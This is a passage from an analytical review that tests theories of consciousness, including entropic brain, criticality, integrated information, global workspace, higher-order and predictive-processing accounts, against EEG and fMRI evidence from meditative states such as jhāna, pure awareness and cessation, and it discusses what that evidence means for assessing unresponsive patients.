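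The best defence of the neuronal version is that the silence may be local. *From macro to micro*, a review of deep sleep, offers this as a possible explanation for large delta waves in conscious people. Frohlich and colleagues describe recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 18 adults with epilepsy. While the patients were awake, about a tenth of the electrodes picked up large delta waves, usually for several days. Only 5% of those electrodes lay over the area where seizures began, so the waves were not simply part of the seizures.

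Scalp EEG can't show whether the rest of the cortex is silent, because synchronized activity dominates the signal. Frohlich and colleagues compare this to a microphone outside a stadium, which picks up the chanting crowd but not the thousands of private conversations that continue inside.

Some slow waves may occur without neurons falling silent. In awake mice, the membrane voltage of neurons in the visual system can oscillate at 3 to 5 Hz without switching between active (up) and silent (down) states. The neurons respond less to what the mouse sees, but the mouse performs no worse on a visual task. Mice with a version of Angelman syndrome have large delta waves in the primary visual cortex, yet children with the syndrome show little sign of the visual impairment that a silent visual cortex should cause.

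So the simple claim about EEG waves is false, but the claim about widespread neuronal silence has not been refuted. Refuting it would require finding neurons that fall silent together across most of a conscious person's cortex. The only realistic way to look for this in jhāna would be to study an experienced meditator who already has electrodes implanted in the brain for epilepsy treatment, and even those would cover only part of the cortex.

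### Complexity and the entropic brain hypothesis

Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues proposed the entropic brain hypothesis in 2014, drawing on brain imaging of people who had taken psychedelic drugs. It links the richness of experience to the entropy of brain activity, meaning how varied and unpredictable the activity is. If a brain spends equal time in each of four patterns, the entropy is 2 bits. If it spends 97% of its time in one pattern and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

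The hypothesis fits much of the evidence. Lempel-Ziv complexity, a practical stand-in for entropy, falls under propofol and in deep sleep. It rises under LSD, psilocybin and low doses of ketamine, which many people say make experience richer. The hypothesis also predicts that consciousness will fade if activity becomes too random.

#### Complexity without consciousness

*Neuroelectrophysiological correlates of extended cessation of consciousness in advanced meditators* concludes that complexity is not sufficient for consciousness. This was already clear for Lempel-Ziv complexity, because random noise scores high on it without being conscious. The cessation data add only a possible example from a living brain, and the evidence for it is not very strong.

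Alpha coma provides a comparison that does not depend on a meditator's memory. *Electrophysiological Signatures of Alpha Coma* (Degano, Misirocchi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 patients in alpha coma with 14 healthy people of similar age resting with closed eyes. Twelve of the patients had suffered a cardiac arrest, and 11 died in hospital. The patients' alpha power did not differ significantly from that of the healthy group, but their sample entropy was clearly higher. Degano and colleagues suggest that the cause may be turbulent activity in a cortex that has lost its normal organization.

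This is probably the best evidence of high entropy in unconscious people, but it is seriously limited because the team removed everything outside the alpha range (8–12 Hz) before calculating entropy. A healthy alpha rhythm is regular and so scores low, which means the result may show only that the patients' alpha was less regular. The patients' power also fell more steeply with frequency, which usually goes with lower complexity across the whole signal. The two groups' recordings also came from different equipment.

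In rats anesthetized with sevoflurane, applying a drug that mimics acetylcholine to the parietal cortex restored Lempel-Ziv complexity to waking levels, but the rats did not move. Applying it to the prefrontal cortex also made the rats begin to behave as if awake. The motionless rats might have been unconscious despite their complex brain activity, or they might have been dreaming. The team looked only for spontaneous movement, not for responses to stimuli.

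#### Complexity when experience becomes simpler

Jhāna is a harder case for the entropic brain hypothesis than cessation. It bears on the hypothesis's main claim, that richer experience goes with higher entropy, and it does not depend on meditators reporting that they experienced nothing. In deep absorption, thoughts stop and the senses fade, so experience seems to become simpler. Yet Mago and colleagues found higher complexity in jhāna than in mindfulness of breathing, and the 30 experienced meditators in *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* had a more complex EEG in "thoughtless emptiness" than at rest.

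Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that an experience can be rich without containing many things. A single feeling of boundless space may be vivid and unusual, and jhāna may be rich in that sense. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test unless researchers decide in advance how to rate richness. If they can count vividness when content is sparse and variety when it is plentiful, almost any rise in entropy will fit the hypothesis.

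A simpler defence of the hypothesis is that Lempel-Ziv complexity is a poor measure of the relevant entropy. It can rise because the alpha rhythm weakens, and alpha weakened in both jhāna and cessation. If so, neither result is strong evidence against the hypothesis, but some of the evidence for it would need the same scrutiny.

The long-term effects of meditation also make it hard to use complexity as a scale of consciousness. Atad and colleagues found that complexity is higher during meditation but lower at baseline in regular practitioners. If complexity measured how conscious someone was, years of practice would make people less conscious whenever they weren't meditating, which nobody proposes. It is more sensible to conclude that differences in complexity within the normal waking range have other causes.

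Complexity may still be necessary for consciousness, since no meditation study has found a conscious person whose complexity was as low as under propofol. But researchers have tested spontaneous complexity less than PCI as a marker of consciousness. Frohlich and colleagues found only two studies, with 27 and 7 participants, that reported how accurately it classified people as conscious or unconscious. The largest test of PCI had 150 participants.

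### Consciousness near a critical point

Several researchers have developed criticality into a theory of consciousness. Walter and Hinterberger (2022), in *Self-organized criticality as a framework for consciousness*, present it as a way to unite existing theories and as a possible surrogate measure of consciousness. *From structure to experience* claims more precisely that the cortex stays near a critical point specifically in conscious states, and that moving far from this point in either direction diminishes consciousness. The paper links movement towards the critical point with richer experience, but notes that few studies have examined this link.

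The proposed reason is that a critical system is sensitive but not unstable, so signals can travel far without dying out or taking over the whole system. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* applies this idea to communication between the cortex and the thalamus, which breaks down in many kinds of unconsciousness. According to *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, activity recorded from both structures was near the edge of chaos during waking, moved away from it under anaesthesia, and locked into repeating cycles during seizures. The closer the activity was to the edge, the more information passed between the structures.

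Criticality can't be sufficient for consciousness, because a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism is also at a critical point. The theory is plausible only as a claim that criticality is necessary for consciousness. Finding that a brain was near-critical during cessation would therefore not refute it, even if the meditator was completely unconscious.

The recordings of brief cessation raise a different problem. The exponent for long-range correlations rose around cessations, as it does under anaesthesia, but van Lutterveld and colleagues cite three studies in which it fell during focused-attention meditation. By this measure, the brain moves closer to criticality when people lose consciousness and further away when they concentrate, which is nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts.

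Walter and Hinterberger's own recordings support the same conclusion, since the exponent fell in all three meditation practices although the meditators were fully conscious. Either a modest move away from criticality does not diminish consciousness, or this exponent does not measure the kind of criticality that matters for consciousness.

Supporters can choose the second answer with some justification. A brain has several critical boundaries, and the branching ratio and measures of chaos gave more sensible results under anaesthesia than the exponent did. Supporters can also say that the brain only has to be near the critical point, but then they need to specify how near with a number. The theory can't fail if the permitted range is wide enough to include every conscious person, or if researchers choose the measure after seeing the results.

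A fair test would use data from waking and anaesthesia to fix the measure and the permitted range, then apply both unchanged to jhāna and pure presence. A meditator who was clearly conscious but as far from the critical point as someone under propofol would be strong evidence against the theory, but nobody has reported such a case so far.

### Integrated information and the silent cortex

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience instead of brain recordings. Each experience is specific, because it differs from countless others, and unified, because a person sees a red ball, not redness and a ball separately. According to the theory, the physical basis of consciousness must have the same properties. It must have many possible states, and its parts must affect one another enough to form a whole.

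The theory calls the amount of integrated information Φ (phi). Roughly, a researcher works out how much information the system's present state carries about its own past and future, then imagines cutting the system into parts where the cut loses the least of that information. Φ is the amount lost. If the separate parts carry just as much information as the whole, Φ is zero, however active they are.

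#### Why silence can support experience

IIT makes an unusual prediction about silent neurons. Suppose neuron C fires whenever neuron A or neuron B fired a moment earlier. If C is able to fire but stays silent, A and B must both have been silent. This rules out three of the four possible combinations of A's and B's states, so if all four were equally likely, C's silence carries two bits of information. If a drug prevents C from firing, its silence is compatible with all four combinations and carries no information.

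Integrated information theory (IIT) predicts that a cortex full of silent neurons could support an experience, perhaps one with almost no content, if those neurons could still respond to and affect one another. In deep sleep, neurons tend to fall silent after any activity, so they can't pass on its effects in the normal way. Under IIT, an alert, quiet cortex is therefore very different from a sleeping one, even if few neurons are firing in either.

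Pure presence fits this prediction best among the meditation cases, since it shows low gamma and low delta power. However, weak activity at the scalp does not prove that the neurons were silent.

Yang and colleagues, in their study of 20 meditators, argue that IIT and global workspace theory both struggle to explain vivid states with little content, because both theories emphasize sensory processing, tasks and narrative thought. This seems wrong about IIT, which doesn't require a person to perform a task or use information, and which predicts that a nearly silent cortex can support vivid experience.

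#### Why complexity is only a proxy

Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain. There are 536,870,911 ways to cut even a 30-part system in two, and the cortex has billions of neurons. Researchers therefore use simpler measures, and Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous activity is a particularly indirect one.

Combining the EEGs of two people in separate rooms would produce a highly varied signal, but the pair would have no integrated information, because neither brain affects the other. Signal diversity would therefore overestimate integrated information. It could underestimate it in the quiet cortex that IIT describes, where there would be little spontaneous activity to measure, although the neurons could respond to one another in many ways.

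IIT's best defence against extended cessation is that a complex EEG does not establish that Φ is high, so unconsciousness with a complex EEG does not contradict the theory. The fMRI results don't settle the matter either. Yang and colleagues suggest that experience may stop in cessation because brain activity is reorganized, not because integration falls. But they measured how closely activity agreed within cubes of tissue 3.3 millimetres wide, which is almost no evidence about integration across the brain.

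PCI is a better proxy because it measures how parts of the cortex affect one another after a disturbance. IIT therefore predicts a high PCI in pure presence, despite the weak spontaneous activity, and a low PCI in cessation if the person is really unconscious. IIT's supporters would find it hard to explain away the opposite results. Confirming the predictions would be less decisive, because other theories also predict that a conscious brain responds in complex ways.

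A more distinctive test would prevent neurons that are already silent from firing. According to IIT, this should change the experience even though no neuron's activity would change. Most other theories imply that it would not. The experiment is far beyond current methods in people, so for now pure presence is consistent with IIT but gives little reason to prefer it.

### One level of consciousness or several dimensions

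Researchers in many of these debates assume that consciousness varies along a single scale. Breyton and colleagues, for example, call consciousness a continuum and place ketamine between waking and the other two anaesthetics. Doctors often use two dimensions instead. *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework of altered states* separates wakefulness from awareness of oneself and the surroundings, which may not occur together after a brain injury.

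Meditation suggests that even two dimensions aren't enough. The table gives rough ratings based on people's reports and behaviour.

| State | Alertness | Contact with surroundings | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary waking | High | High | High |
| Dreaming under ketamine | Unresponsive | Little or none | High |
| Deep jhāna | High | Little | Low |
| Pure presence | High | Often little | Very low |
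| Deep sleep | Low | Little or none | Usually little or none |

Ordinary waking is at least as high as deep sleep in every column, so calling it a higher level of consciousness makes sense. Pure presence and ketamine dreaming can't be ordered this way, because the meditator is more alert but the dreamer experiences more things. Anyone who ranks them with a single score has to choose how much weight to give alertness relative to variety, and brain data can't determine that choice.

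Different measures may track different dimensions of consciousness. Frohlich and colleagues discuss a study of ten healthy people in which spontaneous complexity rose significantly after a low dose of ketamine, while PCI showed a smaller rise that was not significant. The researchers suggested that PCI reflects the brain's capacity for consciousness and that spontaneous complexity reflects the richness of experience. Jhāna doesn't fit the second idea well, because complexity rises as the content of experience diminishes, but the distinction between capacity and content is still useful.

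Slow waves may sometimes mark a loss of contact with the world. In mice, researchers used light to produce a slow rhythm in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, and the animals appeared to dissociate from their surroundings. A patient with epilepsy had a similar rhythm during dissociative episodes. Electrical stimulation reproduced the feeling of dissociation, but interference made it impossible to tell whether the rhythm had also returned. If Dennison's waves do come from the brain, they might reflect the fading of the senses in jhāna and have nothing to do with whether the meditator is conscious.

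None of this rules out a sharp boundary between having some experience and having none. A person could cross that boundary all at once, and their experience could still vary in several ways while they are conscious. PCI's cutoff makes most sense as an attempt to find the boundary. A score of 0.60 doesn't mean that someone is one and a half times as conscious as a person who scores 0.40.

### What this means for unresponsive patients

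A coma-like EEG in a healthy meditator should barely change how doctors assess an unresponsive patient. That assessment should depend on how often people with similar brain injuries are conscious when their EEG looks like that, which can't be estimated from meditators who enter and leave an unusual state at will.

Other patients are more informative. Frohlich and colleagues describe a 1957 study of 66 people with liver disease and related conditions. Of their 157 EEGs, 21 showed large waves at 2 Hz. More than half of these came from patients in "advanced confusion and disorientation", which suggests that they were awake, although the study does not report this explicitly. Estimates of hidden consciousness among patients with disorders of consciousness range from 9% to 43%. These findings give doctors good reason not to treat slow waves as proof of unconsciousness, whatever explains Dennison's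 recordings.

Frohlich and colleagues recommend that clinicians combine delta power with measures of complexity. They also suggest testing PCI in children with Angelman syndrome, if researchers can do so safely. The test would show whether PCI works in people who are clearly conscious despite very large slow waves, which is more relevant to brain-injured patients than anything studies of meditators could show.

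Extended cessation also shouldn't make doctors dismiss signs of consciousness in a patient. Wrongly deciding that a conscious patient feels nothing could lead to untreated pain or the withdrawal of life support, and the evidence from cessation is much too weak to justify that risk. Alpha coma is more useful in practice as a warning, because it shows that a normal amount of alpha on an EEG is not reassuring if the rhythm is spread across the head and doesn't react to sound or touch.

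Meditators could still help show what a low PCI means. Researchers validated the 0.31 cutoff mainly in people having ordinary waking experiences or dreams, which are usually detailed. A brain-injured patient might have a much simpler experience. If PCI stayed above the cutoff in pure presence, doctors could be more confident that the test detects experience with very little content. If it fell below the cutoff in meditators who were plainly awake, a low score in a patient would be weaker evidence that the patient was unconscious.

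## What the cases imply for theories based on representation

Some theories tie consciousness to what brain activity represents, regardless of its pattern. A brain state represents something if it stands for the world being a certain way and can be inaccurate. For example, someone who mistakes a coat on a door for a burglar represents a burglar who isn't there. Pure awareness looks like a problem for these theories because it seems to represent nothing.

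### Three theories

According to representationalism, what an experience represents determines what it is like to have it. Seeing a tomato differs from seeing a lime, on this view, only because the two experiences represent different colours and shapes. The brain also represents many things unconsciously, so most representationalists add a condition, for example that the content must be available for beliefs and decisions.

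In higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when a person represents themselves as being in it. A driver lost in thought may see a bend and steer round it without consciously seeing it, because they do not represent themselves as seeing it. This higher-order representation need not itself be conscious. If it had to be, it would need a third representation to make it conscious, and so on without end.

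Global workspace theory holds that many specialized processes run in the brain at once and compete with each other. A content becomes conscious when it wins this competition and long-range connections broadcast it widely, so that the person can remember it, report it and act on it. The neuronal version of the theory gives a central role to connections between the frontal and parietal cortex and the thalamus.

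### The argument from contentless experience

The case against all three theories can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. Meditators are conscious during pure awareness.
2. In at least some cases, they experience no objects, such as sounds, thoughts, feelings or a self.
3. An experience without objects represents nothing.
4. If consciousness depends on representation, every conscious experience represents something.
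5. Therefore, consciousness does not depend on representation.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of these theories has to reject a premise. The first premise is hard to reject because people remember having been vividly awake.

The second is less secure. *Content-Free Awareness*, an EEG and fMRI study of an expert meditator, notes that researchers still debate whether such states exist, and most reports mention some quality, such as silence or peace. Meditators may also miss faint content, just as people often notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops. But a defender can say this about any report, so the reply is useful only if the defender names the missed content in advance and says how an interviewer could find it.

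The third premise does not distinguish between experiencing no object and representing nothing. A person can experience no object while the brain still represents something, such as its own condition. Most of the serious replies start from this distinction.

The fourth premise threatens some theories more than others. Global workspace theory requires something to broadcast. Higher-order theory also requires a representation, but the meditator need not notice it. The stronger version of representationalism says that the character of an experience is its content, so an experience without content is impossible. The weaker version says only that two experiences can't differ in character unless they differ in content. That would allow experiences without content, provided they all had the same character.

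Two experiences with no content that felt different from each other would refute the weaker version too. The differences between traditions' accounts aren't evidence of such a pair, because they suggest that some content remained.

### What pure awareness might represent

In *Minimal phenomenal experience (2020)*, Metzinger distinguishes the feeling of wakefulness from tonic alertness, the brain's baseline readiness to respond. This baseline changes slowly, unlike the brief rise in alertness after a warning sound. Metzinger proposes that pure awareness is the brain's model of tonic alertness. He also describes pure awareness as an experience of openness, in which a person is ready to know something without yet knowing anything in particular.

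Metzinger's proposal fits the reports well. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that the state feels wakeful, involves no concepts and is unaffected by passing events, as one would expect of a model of something as simple and slow to change as alertness. But the brain also monitors blood pressure, which nobody feels directly, so Metzinger needs a further reason why the model of alertness is conscious.

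If pure awareness represents alertness, it should sometimes be wrong. A person might feel wide awake when their pupils and reaction times indicate low alertness. Pure awareness in deep sleep, if it occurs, could be an extreme case. Regular errors of this kind would support Metzinger's proposal over the view that the feeling of wakefulness is alertness itself.

Gauvry (2026), in *Current Challenges in Modeling Minimal Phenomenal Experiences (MPE)*, considers hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy that disconnects one half of the brain. This is a hard case for any model meant to cover all consciousness, because the disconnected half cannot report anything and has lost much of its contact with the brainstem systems that regulate alertness.

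Another reply is that pure awareness represents itself. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE) (2025)* describes it mathematically as a reflexive form of awareness. This avoids the conclusion that the state represents nothing, but self-reference alone provides little content. For example, the sentence "This sentence is about itself" has a subject but gives almost no information about it. A defender of this reply has to say what the state represents itself as being. The natural answer is "a state of knowing", which is close to Metzinger's openness.

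### Awareness without representation

The neuroscientist Zoran Josipovic argues that awareness knows itself directly, without representing itself, and he rejects the search for a hidden content. He compares awareness to a mirror, which makes every reflection possible but is not changed by any of them.

Josipovic's view has some appeal. A representation normally stands for something else and can be inaccurate. It is hard to see how someone could be wrong about being aware at all, so awareness of awareness may not be a representation in the way that perceiving a tomato is.

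Critics reply that people cannot tell from having an experience how it is produced. Vision also seems to put us in direct contact with objects, although the brain does a lot of processing to produce what we see. Philosophers call this transparency, because we seem to look straight through the representation. A model of alertness could be transparent in the same way and feel like awareness knowing itself.

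*The Quality of Consciousness*, a review of Metzinger's later book, quotes his conclusion that there is "a distinct phenomenal character of awareness itself". Josipovic could agree with that, but he and Metzinger disagree about what produces this character, and more descriptions of it won't settle the question. Josipovic's view would be easier to test if he identified a brain process that produces awareness and showed that it carries no information about the body, the world or the brain itself.

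### Meditation as a loss of prediction

Predictive processing offers an account of how content could disappear. In this framework, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they fail. The size of the correction depends on precision, which is the confidence the brain gives to the prediction and to the input. Suppose you expect a room to be at 20 degrees and a thermometer reads 21. If you trust your expectation and the thermometer equally, your new estimate is 20.5. If you trust the thermometer less, your estimate stays closer to 20.

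Much of ordinary experience consists of such predictions. Seeing a teacup includes expectations about how it would feel to lift it and drink from it, and these assume a body, a future and a self that will drink. *From many to (n)one* (Laukkonen and Slagter, 2021) argues that meditation gradually removes these expectations, beginning with those furthest from the present.

In focused attention, the meditator gives high precision to one present sensation, usually the breath. Thoughts about the past and future get less weight and arise less often. In open monitoring, the meditator gives everything that arises the same, fairly low precision, and so senses it without evaluating it or reacting. In nondual awareness, where the division between self and object disappears, the meditator stops expecting anything, even of the next moment, so nothing sustains concepts, time or the self.

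Laukkonen and colleagues later extended this sequence to cessation. They suggest that the expectation of being awake is the last to disappear. They also propose a second mechanism, in which brain areas stop communicating well enough to sustain a unified experience. They call both ideas speculative.

One of their own observations is hard to reconcile with the first idea. The adept in their preliminary recording had decided to stay in extended cessation for 90 minutes. The first eye movements came at about 90 minutes, heart rate rose by ten beats a minute, and the adept's eyes opened after 104 minutes. If the brain was tracking time, it still had some expectation of waking up. Perhaps a timing process deep in the brain can run without the expectation that supports awareness, but then the account needs to specify which expectations matter.

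### The Beautiful Loop theory

The 2021 account explains how experience thins out, but not why any of this processing is conscious to begin with. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, propose three conditions for consciousness:

- The brain simulates a world, which sets the limits of what the organism can know or act on.
- Possible interpretations compete to enter this model, and those that fit together and reduce long-term uncertainty win.
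- The brain shares the resulting model throughout its own hierarchy, so that the model comes to include the fact that it exists.

They call the third condition "epistemic depth", which *Awareness of being* describes as the clarity or intensity of knowing itself. Laukkonen writes that a unified model is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient until the brain feeds it back in this way.

Like global workspace theory, the theory requires information to spread widely, but this information must include the model's own existence. In pure awareness, the simulated world could shrink to almost nothing while the loop continued. This account of pure awareness is another form of the self-representation reply, so the theory remains representational.

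It also accounts well for the loss of self, because a model can include its own existence without including a person. *Consciousness in active inference*, which uses the same framework, ties consciousness to a deep model of the self as something that controls what happens. The paper defends this idea against the objection that people can lose their sense of self under psychedelics, but pure awareness is harder to reconcile with it if no self-model remains.

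### Why entropy might rise as content falls

The EEG of jhāna is more varied than that of mindfulness, although jhāna seems to have less content. In *The Complex Brain Hypothesis*, Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2026) try to explain this by distinguishing entropy from model complexity. Entropy here is how spread out the brain's beliefs are. Model complexity, which differs from Lempel-Ziv complexity, is how far the evidence moves those beliefs from what the brain expected. They propose that richness of experience rises and falls with model complexity.

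For simple bell-shaped beliefs, model complexity is:

½ × [ln(V₀/V₁) + (V₁ + d²)/V₀ − 1]

V₀ is the variance of the belief before the evidence, V₁ is the variance afterwards, and d is how far the estimate moves. Variance is the inverse of precision, so a large variance means low confidence. The table applies the formula to the room you expect to be at 20 degrees and a thermometer that reads 21.

| | Variance of expectation | Variance of reading | New estimate | Variance of new estimate | Model complexity |
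|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perception | 1 | 1 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Psychedelics | 4 | 1 | 20.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Deep absorption | 4 | 16 | 20.2 | 3.2 | 0.02 |

Psychedelics and absorption both loosen expectations, which leaves the brain's beliefs more spread out. The senses still change those beliefs a lot under psychedelics, but absorption also reduces the senses' influence, and the beliefs hardly move.

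The explanation works better for absorption than for psychedelics. With a reading of 24, model complexity is about 2.10 in ordinary perception and 1.68 under psychedelics, so the order of the two reverses. In absorption it is still 0.09. Mago and colleagues also acknowledge that the entropy of beliefs differs from the entropy of brain activity. EEG measures only brain activity, so the theory has to assume that the two entropies rise together.

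A theory that allows experience with almost no model complexity is also hard to reconcile with other theories of its kind. Rorot (2021) reviewed these theories in *Bayesian theories of consciousness* and concluded that they seemed to require at least a precise and complex internal model for consciousness. Either very little complexity is enough to meet that requirement, or pure awareness is a counterexample to it.

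### What the account predicted

Much of the evidence came before the theory. Laukkonen and Slagter presented their account as consistent with the evidence available at the time, which is a lower standard than predicting new results. Laukkonen and colleagues published their explanation of cessation together with the finding of weak alpha connectivity it was meant to explain.

The loss of self provides a stricter test. *MindBlog's When the Self Dissolves, the Precuneus Goes Quiet (2026)* describes a preregistered MEG study by Trautwein and colleagues in which 46 meditators alternated between dissolving their sense of a boundary around the self and deliberately maintaining it. Beta power fell when the boundary dissolved, with a peak at 27 Hz. Only people who reported the most complete dissolution showed this fall in the posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus, near the midline at the back of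 the brain.

Some models link beta activity to top-down predictions, so the result fits the account. But by 2013, eight years before Laukkonen and Slagter published, smaller studies had connected weaker beta activity with the loss of self. The experiment also compared only two conditions, so it could not show that different styles of meditation lie on a single path.

The rise in entropy is a partial success for these theories. Before the 2025 paper on jhāna appeared, *Pure Awareness, Entropy, and the Foundation of Perception (2024)* had proposed that pure awareness combines higher entropy with lower complexity. But some studies had already found a more varied EEG in meditation. The 2024 paper also attributes pure awareness to a shift of precision towards the lower, sensory levels of the hierarchy, while *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* places jhāna at the higher, abstract levels. If opposite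 mechanisms both raise entropy, measuring entropy can't show which is right.

*The Complex Brain Hypothesis* also predicts low entropy in nondual awareness, because the brain has found a very economical model. It cites one practitioner whose Lempel-Ziv complexity fell, but this result was already known when the paper was written. The theory can now accommodate high entropy in one low-content state and low entropy in another. To be testable, it needs a way to classify a new state before anyone looks at the EEG.

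The account clearly predicts the order in which experience returns after cessation. Laukkonen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that simple wakefulness returns first, then sensation, and then thought, which reaches further beyond the present. The reports that Yang and colleagues collected only partly fit this order. Objectless awareness came first, but two of the three participants then regained thought before bodily sensation. The paper's discussion instead puts sensation before thought and does not explain the discrepancy. Whether the prediction is right remains unclear until someone resolves it.

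Other predictions remain untested. Laukkonen and colleagues expect visual illusions to weaken after cessation and people to switch between tasks more easily, because old expectations have less influence. They also expect weaker responses to pain and sudden noise during cessation itself.

In *Active inference, computational phenomenology, and advanced meditation*, Tal, Wright and colleagues (2026) reviewed the models in this field and found that they share precision weighting as a mechanism but largely do not address nondual awareness and cessation. A change in precision can explain almost any experience if researchers choose afterwards which level of the hierarchy changed. The models will be more convincing when they specify in advance which level changes and how to measure it.

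### Where the theories differ

The table shows what each theory has to say about the three states if the meditators' reports are accurate.

| Theory | Deep jhāna | Pure awareness | Extended cessation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | A few simple contents, such as boundless space | At least one content, perhaps alertness | No content that meets the extra condition for consciousness |
| Higher-order theory | The meditator represents being absorbed | The meditator represents being aware, without noticing it | No higher-order representation of a current state |
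| Global workspace theory | One content dominates the workspace | A very simple content fills the workspace | No broadcast |
| Non-representational awareness | Awareness with a subtle object | Awareness alone | Awareness itself stops |
| Beautiful Loop theory | A simple world model that includes itself | Little besides the model's knowledge of itself | The loop stops |

If a meditator can wake from cessation at a chosen time or in response to a chosen signal, the brain must still represent something during cessation. All the representational theories allow for this, because each holds that consciousness requires more than representation. They differ about which additional requirement is lost during cessation.

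Global workspace theory explains consciousness by the widespread broadcasting of information. Yang and colleagues regard their fMRI results in cessation as broadly compatible with this, because regional homogeneity fell in several areas that integrate information. But regional homogeneity is a local measure, so it is weak evidence about communication between distant areas. They had earlier presented the same project as a challenge to the theory, and they rightly say that their study does not test any one theory.

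Pure presence is harder for global workspace theory to explain than cessation is. Broadcasting content widely should produce detectable activity across the brain, but Boly and colleagues found weaker EEG power across a broad range of frequencies during pure presence. Supporters could reply that steady, simple content needs little activity. They would then have to find that content in both frontal and parietal areas during pure presence, and show that it disappears in cessation.

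Higher-order theorists often place the crucial representations in the prefrontal cortex. If they are right, briefly disrupting the relevant part of it with magnetic pulses should interrupt pure awareness, even if the rest of the brain remains in an alert state. Representationalists need not expect that interruption. The finding of lower prefrontal homogeneity in jhāna cannot replace this experiment.

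Researchers could test Metzinger's proposal against the idea that awareness represents only itself by giving meditators a mild stimulant or sedative. If pure awareness represents alertness, its strength should change as the drug changes alertness, but there is no particular reason to expect this if it represents only itself. The drug could also disturb the meditation, so researchers would need to compare its effects on pure awareness with its effects on concentration.

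The Beautiful Loop theory predicts that feedback through the brain's hierarchy continues in pure awareness and fails in cessation. This prediction would distinguish the theory from those that require only a world model, but to test it, researchers first need a measure of epistemic depth that does not depend on asking the meditator.

Jonathan Lieberman and Matthew Sacchet favour this kind of comparison in their 2025 review, *Toward a neuroscience of consciousness using advanced meditation*. As NeuroBriefs (2026) describes it, they propose finding the simplest conscious state and building a theory from there. Ordinary waking combines awareness with perception, memory, emotion and a sense of self, so it is hard to tell which brain activity belongs to awareness. Deep absorption removes many of these other elements, and cessation may remove awareness too. If a meditator could enter both on request,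 researchers could compare them within one brain.

This approach assumes that a simple experience has a simple basis in the brain, which may be false. Keeping out sounds, thoughts and the sense of self for half an hour could require a lot of control that consciousness does not need. Losoncz questions Metzinger's view that meditation is the best way to study pure awareness in *Is Meditation the Royal Road That Leads to Pure Consciousness?* If people also reach this state spontaneously or with drugs, researchers could look for what those cases share with meditation and treat the rest as a product of the method.
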